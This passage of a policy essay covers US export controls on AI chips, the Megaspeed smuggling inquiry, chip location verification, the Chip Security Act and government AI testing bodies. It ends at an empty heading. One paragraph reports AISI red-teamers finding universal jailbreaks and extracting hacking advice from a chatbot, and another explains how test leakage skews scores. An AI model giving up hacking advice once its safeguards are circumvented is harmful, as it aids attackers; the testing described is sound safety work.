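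The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS threatens import restrictions or harsher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It has to rely on such threats because it can't send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent.

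Data centres, foundries and exporters must do much of the enforcement work by investigating their customers, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. A cloud provider may find it difficult to recognise a Chinese company that rents through a chain of subsidiaries, and a US official may find it even harder. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. This exemption is hard to police because the same chips can run a recommender system and then train a language model later that day.

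The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury ordered and wrote the rule. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to answer technical questions about the rule and decide on the licences, so the officials who must make it work may have had little say in its design.

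CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the government issued the 132-page text without asking for comments first. Export law allows this, and the public has until January 19, 2027 to respond. Asking for comments first would have given customers time to stockpile, but it might also have exposed mistakes. Not all of the industry was surprised, since Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a draft in August.

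The long delay was only partly a failure of law. BIS's own opinion had kept rentals outside the controls, and the government narrowed that opinion in 2026 without a new statute. It could presumably have tried the same in 2022. A court might still decide that the rule goes too far, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. Congress is also considering a remote-access bill that would give the controls a firmer legal basis.

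A week before the rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was already imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. A chip maker can change its sales terms quickly, and partners who depend on it for scarce chips have a strong reason to agree. But Nvidia can drop the quota whenever it chooses, while the rule also applies to its competitors and remains in force regardless of Nvidia's commercial interests.

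### Staff, money and smuggled chips

BIS is small for what it has to do. Its budget for the 2024 fiscal year was about $191 million, which would buy fewer than 5,000 H100s. It had fewer than 600 staff, with roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and they covered machine tools, software and other goods as well as chips. These figures predate the new rule, which requires BIS to handle licensing for five more countries and to judge who ultimately controls a data centre's customers.

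Officers abroad matter because much of the checking happens there. In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer and looks for the goods. A dozen officers can visit only a small share of the buyers, and a buyer who expects the visit can arrange to show the official the right servers. More money would help fairly directly, unlike at HealthCare.gov, where the problem was mostly who was in charge.

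Chips have certainly reached China illegally, but how many is much less clear. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that computers containing the company's chips "are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they draw. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to one million chips. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, and is based partly on private sources.

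The public part of its method compares trade statistics. Taiwan, where most AI servers originate, records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where the goods were made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. China's figure for the value of servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for shipments to China.

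A gap like this is normal in trade data, and the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues looked at the average price. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one with eight advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

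At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The trade statistics for 2026 therefore support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on data that outsiders can't examine, including data on re-exports from the United States, which the firm believes are the largest source. Some of the servers might also contain chips the seller was licensed to export. The price evidence makes large-scale diversion hard to dismiss, but the total could be wrong by a wide margin.

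Black-market prices roughly indicate how well the controls work. According to Downing's headline, the price of a smuggled rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has surged to $2.8 million. Buyers would not pay a growing premium if the chips were easy to get, so the controls seem to be causing a shortage even though some chips get through.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of December 2026, no one had announced charges against either company.

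The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account in a joint statement dated November 16, 2026, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted the next day. Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

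Press reports describe the months after the visit differently. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, recounts New York Times reporting that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed it to Justice after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators and cited the approval of senior Commerce officials. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) also alleges that investigators then had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials deny that their superiors told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the inquiry.

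EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a less suspicious reason for the pause. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold off so that two sets of investigators do not question the same witnesses. The joint statement fits either explanation, because the departments gave no date for the handover and did not mention the lawyer's call.

The other dispute is about the Entity List, a public register of foreign companies to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. The Financial Times reported that Commerce had delayed listing Megaspeed, according to another Taiwanese report, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026). Megaspeed was still not on the list in mid-November, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Commerce can list a company without a criminal conviction, although it might hold back to avoid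 disrupting the criminal case. Nvidia acted much faster, but its "no sell" list binds only Nvidia, while an Entity List entry would apply to every exporter and reseller of American chips.

In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former officials accuse the department under Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS reported on December 3 that dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips had nearly stopped in 2025, and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. One former official in that report said "Cases died inside Commerce," as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

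In November, the departments defended their record by citing charges against 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also cited an eighteen-fold rise in penalties since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases, so it is weak evidence of chip enforcement. The charges are better evidence that the government was enforcing the law. They do not settle the dispute, however, because cases that investigators took from Commerce to the FBI could also have led to charges.

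The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not testify voluntarily on December 17. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Lack of skill explains little of the Megaspeed case. Within about a year, BIS identified the company, got Nvidia's attention and entered the building with the help of a foreign police force. It also had the legal power to do this. A larger budget might have allowed more such visits elsewhere, but it would not have helped if, as the former officials allege, their superiors stopped them from pursuing cases. If the allegations are true, the main failure was a lack of will; otherwise, the case may simply be slow, as complicated criminal cases across several countries often are.

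### Plan A and the comparison with controlled medicines

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a much stricter system called Plan A. It is meant to support an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Neither country would have to trust the other, because both would know where all the AI chips are.

Under the scheme Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten, factories that make AI chips would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Companies that buy the chips would have to do the same, and would need permission to resell them. Data centres would also have to register and be very secure against cyberattack. Those that train AI models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, the chips would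 contain cryptographic software that would let either government halt them. That technology may not be ready in time, so cruder off-switches would be used at first.

Critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia". Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections. Pharmacies also have to guard against theft and record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. Alexander thinks chips would be easier to regulate, because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them.

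He acknowledges that under the medicine rules, doctors and patients lose time to forms, and shortages sometimes leave patients without their medicine. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

The reaction to the November rule supports part of this argument. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro held back servers that customers had already ordered, and that banks paused loans for related projects. BIS did not need to inspect anyone, because the few large companies that control most of the supply had a lot to lose and complied when they read the rule.

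But chips have evaded the export controls mainly after the first sale, when servers pass through resellers and shell companies in several countries. The number of factories matters much less at that stage. Controls on medicines have the same weakness. American manufacturers and distributors of prescription opioids had to register and report their shipments, yet huge quantities of pills still reached the illegal market. Chips are easier for inspectors to find than pills because a cluster runs for years in one building and uses a lot of electricity. This helps less near the November threshold, where 760 H100s would draw only about a megawatt.

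The size of the companies also both helps and hinders enforcement. Regulators can easily find Nvidia and serve it with an order, but Nvidia can reach senior officials in a way that a small pharmacy can't. If the allegations about the Megaspeed inquiry are true, this influence damaged enforcement more than any shortage of inspectors did.

Some objections to Plan A concern freedom more than enforcement. After 2030, the plan would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander accepts that this is a real drawback. Plan A would make companies publish their research methods instead, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. He worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and leave out the publication requirement, which would concentrate power in the companies and governments that Plan A is supposed to restrain.

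People also ask whether licensing AI chips would lead to licensing laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, so ordinary devices are safe to ignore for now. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan would have governments cap and trade the output, or redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects growth at current rates to reach that point in the mid-2030s. The exemption for consumer devices therefore depends on production levels, though any restrictions would affect manufacturers well before consumers.

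Others object that the danger is still too speculative to justify such rules. Alexander answers that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A soon, and that in the scenario they wait until 2028 or 2029. He adds that the January 2026 conditions, which include customer checks and laboratory tests, already do much of what the plan proposes and drew almost no protest. This is a fair reply to critics who consider paperwork for chip makers tyrannical. It is less persuasive about the off-switch, which has no counterpart in the rules for medicines and would let two governments shut down other people's computers.

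Plan A would fill a gap in the American system, which has no complete register of who owns the chips and where they are. However, the register would rely on accurate reports, and a reseller willing to smuggle chips would also be willing to report falsely that they were still in Kuala Lumpur. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the site or obtain evidence of location from the chips themselves.

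## Checking where an AI chip is: Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Delay-based location verification estimates a chip's location remotely by timing how long the chip takes to respond to a message. Nvidia has built a version that its customers can choose to install, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check on every advanced AI chip exported from the United States.

### What a fast answer proves

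Modern AI chips carry a secret cryptographic key installed by the manufacturer. To check a chip, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server confirms that the signature belongs to that particular chip. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

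The server also measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out Hainan, China's large southern island, which is about 2,000 km away. Confirming that a chip is in Taiwan rather than mainland China is harder because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A server on Taiwan's west coast would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland.

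A slow answer proves much less, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes or waits in queues. A chip that answers in 40 milliseconds could be 4,000 km away or in the next town. A smuggler can easily delay an answer, but this only widens the circle in which the chip might be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a suspiciously wide circle could alert a regulator.

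Making a chip look closer than it is takes more work. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract its key and install it in a computer in the permitted country. They propose identifying chips by small quirks of their hardware instead. An unusually direct private cable could also make a chip look closer. It can't exceed the physical limit, but many location systems assume that ordinary traffic takes indirect routes, so they convert each delay into a shorter distance than the limit allows. If a system treats 10 milliseconds as 500 km, a chip 900 km away on a straight cable could appear to be within 500 km. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that an adversary could take over the landmark servers.

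Even a perfectly accurate location check doesn't identify who is using the chip, and that person may be renting it from another country. The check also can't work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, when much smuggling happens. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

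### Tests and costs

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, so a working system might not need its own landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". Neither account gives a figure for its accuracy.

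In a related test, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) timed signals between a cloud GPU server and points around the world. In one measurement, 30 of 48 points gave usable times, and the tightest limit on the server's location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. A circle that size would often be too large to tell one Asian country from another. The timings also ruled out nine of 11 false locations and accepted the true one.

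Accuracy improves greatly with more servers nearby. The technical outline *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 experiment that used 80 landmark servers to locate ordinary internet computers in Europe to within about 100 km. Another experiment reached similar precision in the United States with 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. A regulator could not rely on the same precision in Malaysia or Thailand until someone repeated the work there with real AI chips.

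Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The top of that range is less than a tenth of BIS's 2024 budget. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which produced these estimates and has promoted location checks since 2024. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

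### Nvidia's monitoring software

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a location check and was demonstrating it privately (*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*). According to Slashdot's summary, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, the check times messages between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs.

That month Nvidia announced a broader monitoring product, now called Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program on its own machines. The program reports how much power the chips draw, how busy they are, how well their memory and network links are working, and whether any chips are overheating or failing. It also shows whether all the machines have the same software settings. Nvidia has since made the product generally available, and Converge Digest reports that it is free.

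The data go to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so outsiders can see what it collects, but Nvidia controls the service that receives the data. The software has no remote shutdown, and the company told reporters "There is no kill switch," according to Wccftech.

Nvidia has been less open about location. When the news broke, Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

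Fleet Intelligence has a large gap as an enforcement tool. Its cryptographic check of a chip's integrity works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev. For an H100, Nvidia has to trust the agent's reports, which a dishonest owner could falsify because the agent runs on the owner's machine. This matters little for the tool's intended use, finding overheating chips, because customers have no reason to falsify their own data.

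### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga and colleagues from both parties introduced a House version six days later. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, extended the deadline to one year. It also changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms to "secured by" them, which allowed methods that leave the chip unchanged. The draft lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, timed messages to landmark servers, and any other method that Commerce considers reliable enough. Exporters with a licence would have to tell BIS if they obtained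 credible information that a chip had been moved, changed hands or been tampered with. Commerce could keep a register of where the chips are and who is using them.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 kept the one-year deadline and the choice of methods. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in one case moved serial-number labels from real servers to dummies to fool inspectors. A dummy has no key, so it could not respond to a landmark server.

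Letting companies choose a method has a drawback, because some of the permitted methods are much easier to cheat than others. CSET nevertheless recommends starting with a flexible rule, so that companies can test several methods before BIS decides which to require. This seems sensible given how little anyone has tested these methods on AI chips, as long as the trial period ends.

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the Senate, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott did not signal support for a group of chip bills until December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always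 passes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act. As of December 9 both chambers still had to vote, and Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that they would probably do so within days. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement might not apply until December 2027.

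### The dispute over the bill

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account. However, Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that sending limited location data was technically feasible, so it very likely believes it can build the check. That does not show whether the check would work well across a million chips.

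The industry worries that foreign customers will not want chips that report to Americans, and will buy from Huawei or another Chinese company when those chips are good enough. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that a government that can't track chips has to restrict sales to whole countries, which drives away more customers. The November 2026 licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries support this argument. But the bill doesn't require BIS to lift those restrictions once the chips are traceable, so customers could face both tracking and sales restrictions.

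In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown, TechInformed reports. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Supporters of the bill respond that a timed message reveals a chip's position only to within about 50 miles, and nothing about the work it is doing. This is true of the method itself, but a foreign regulator may reasonably worry about later updates to the software. Publishing the code would help if the buyer could confirm that the published version was the one running.

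The CAIS Action Fund also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The July 2025 draft states only that nothing in it should be read as *directing* Commerce to require a mechanism such as a kill switch, which is different from prohibiting one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is more worried about attackers. Hospitals and military systems in the United States and allied countries use the same chips, and a flaw in the location software might let an intruder find or disable those systems. The Center compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. Supporters reply that location checks would give no access to data and would use identity functions the chips already have. The comparison does seem strained for a program that only answers timed messages. Still, Avellar and Grunewald expect manufacturers to add new firmware and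 connect the chips to outside servers, and any such addition gives attackers another target. Sites that keep their machines offline could use audits instead.

The Center also argues that delay-based methods are too unreliable to use at scale. Trade associations want companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it, but the CAIS Action Fund objects that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. Even small error rates matter when so many chips are checked. If landmark servers checked a million chips every day and one check in 10,000 wrongly failed, a small agency would have 100 false alarms a day to investigate. The technical outline recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days. That would remove errors caused by brief congestion, but not those with lasting causes, such as a cable that follows an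 unusual route.

Finally, BIS might struggle to interpret even accurate data. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American cloud company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case, so BIS would still need to investigate customers under the remote-access rule. Supporters answer part of this objection by having companies receive the data and report only credible evidence of diversion. But chip makers earn money from sales to smugglers too, so they may be slow to judge such evidence credible. CSET would instead have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, and make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be.

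### Smugglers will not opt in

Nvidia knows how to build a location check and can send it to customers as a software update, but it can't make a smuggler install it. A shell company planning to ship its servers to Shenzhen will decline the software, though an honest data centre in Kuala Lumpur may accept it to get free monitoring.

Under a legal requirement, a missing response becomes suspicious. If BIS knows a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and the chip hasn't responded for a month, it can send an inspector or demand an explanation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest it could also pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, which would work even for chips that never go online. All of this requires a register, a duty to respond and penalties for refusing, which only a government can impose.

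The government may not have needed to wait for the Act. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can make verification a condition of an export. In a letter of March 20, 2026, Cotton and Huizenga asked Commerce to start requiring technical safeguards while Congress considered the bill (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government still cares about limiting China's access to chips.

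Even if a law requires location checks, a chip that has already reached Shenzhen will keep working whether or not it responds to them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Smugglers would then have a reason to want their chips checked, but the government would have a power much closer to the remote shutdown that Nvidia says its chips do not have.

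## Government AI testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous takes much more engineering skill than timing a chip's reply. Since 2023 Britain and the United States have each tried to build that skill in government by hiring specialists to test frontier models. Neither testing body can order a company to do anything, and both depend on developers for access to models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money than its American counterpart.

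### Money, pay and access at AISI

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. The government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, then turned it into an institute, which Sunak announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

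The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Most of its job offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including a "technical talent allowance" on top of the base salary, according to an advert that Jobs Radar reposted. The advert places the job outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. Britain has therefore at least partly dealt with one of the most common obstacles to hiring engineers, the civil-service pay scale.

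The hiring rules are also looser than usual. Technical candidates take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and the AI Security Institute can sponsor visas for almost any nationality, though staff in other roles have to meet the normal civil-service nationality rules. Security vetting is harder to speed up. The middle levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten, so a researcher who has just moved to the UK can start testing models long before seeing the most secret intelligence about who might misuse them.

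AISI still pays far less than the companies it tests. The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. Because AISI relies on people making this kind of sacrifice, it will probably lose many of them after a few years. Its careers page already quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director.

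AISI has unusually good access to models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held it back from the public because of its hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. But The New York Times says AISI's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained and created, while the institute's website says companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true of different companies, and the companies decide how much to show AISI.

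### What AISI's tests found

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems and published the main trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To test hacking skills, it gave models tasks of graded difficulty and normally ran each task ten times per model. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. By late 2025 they completed 50% on average, and one model had completed tasks that normally require a human with more than ten years of experience.

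In biology, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. The group with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 5% of that group had succeeded, about 20% of the group with the models would have; if 20% had, about 54% would have. A novice with a feasible protocol would still have to carry it out in a laboratory.

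AISI's staff also look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. The time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. In spring 2026 they took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. After such tests they tell the company what they found, and it tries to fix the fault and reports back.

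A model may fail a hacking task on a small computing budget and pass it on a larger one, so a low-budget test can make a dangerous model look safe. In a July 2026 briefing, AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

These results are good evidence that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, but weaker evidence that it can regulate the companies, because AISI has never had to decide that a model was too dangerous to release and then defend that decision. The government said the trends report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

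### The American centre

The US body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

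CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026. At AISI's top ordinary salary of £145,000, or about $195,000, $10 million would pay 51 people and leave nothing for computing. BIS, which is in the same department as CAISSI, has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement alone.

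The administration hired a director for the US centre in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Britain's AISI also has an interim director, a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The US centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why.

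CAISSI has partly made up for its lack of staff by working with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses. The two began a research partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. In October 2026 Scale released the first result, a set of 600 questions whose answers could have harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models answered accurately about half the time, and the best did so about 67% of the time. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

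The partnership gave the government a test it might not have been able to write alone, and Scale learned from the government which risks mattered. But it took 20 months to produce one benchmark in one field. Scale says it could easily do the same in other fields, but Scale would be selling the service, and CAISI would need enough chemists and engineers of its own to judge the quality of the questions.

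### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

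Critics fear that political appointees will soften or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A tester whose superiors also promote American AI has an obvious reason to be cautious about reporting bad news, and an informal arrangement gives outsiders little to check. Others think CAISSI will gain influence, and perhaps a bigger budget, from being near the president. Test results are of little use if they never reach the person making the decision, as happened with the warnings about HealthCare.gov.

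Closeness to the head of government does not seem enough to ruin a testing body. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute counts Downing Street's support among its strengths. AISI has still kept publishing, although it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. If CAISSI published its results, others could see whether the White House was acting on them.

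The timing doesn't show who caused the reports to stop. Congress was asking about the missing reports two months before news of the move. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage the centre, so the White House may already have been involved. As of November the budget was still $10 million and did not reflect the promised benefits.

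### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave intelligence and security agencies the leading role in judging frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order lists NIST as a body to consult but does not name CAISI.

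Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps select those partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, but industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

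The 30 days may be too short for the expensive testing that AISI recommends, and a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and provides no new funding. It also says that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract spies and hackers.

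In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although partners get early use of some of the world's most powerful models, so a company that the government turns down cannot show that it should have qualified.

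Keeping the tests secret is useful because developers can train a model on questions that have leaked, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score well or badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. Liu proposes keeping them secret but adding a second group of experts. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

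This would probably catch technical errors, but it would take some time. It would protect less against political pressure, because the research centres depend on the Defense Department for funding, and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor in this position may find it harder to tell the NSA that it is wrong than to tell a developer.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

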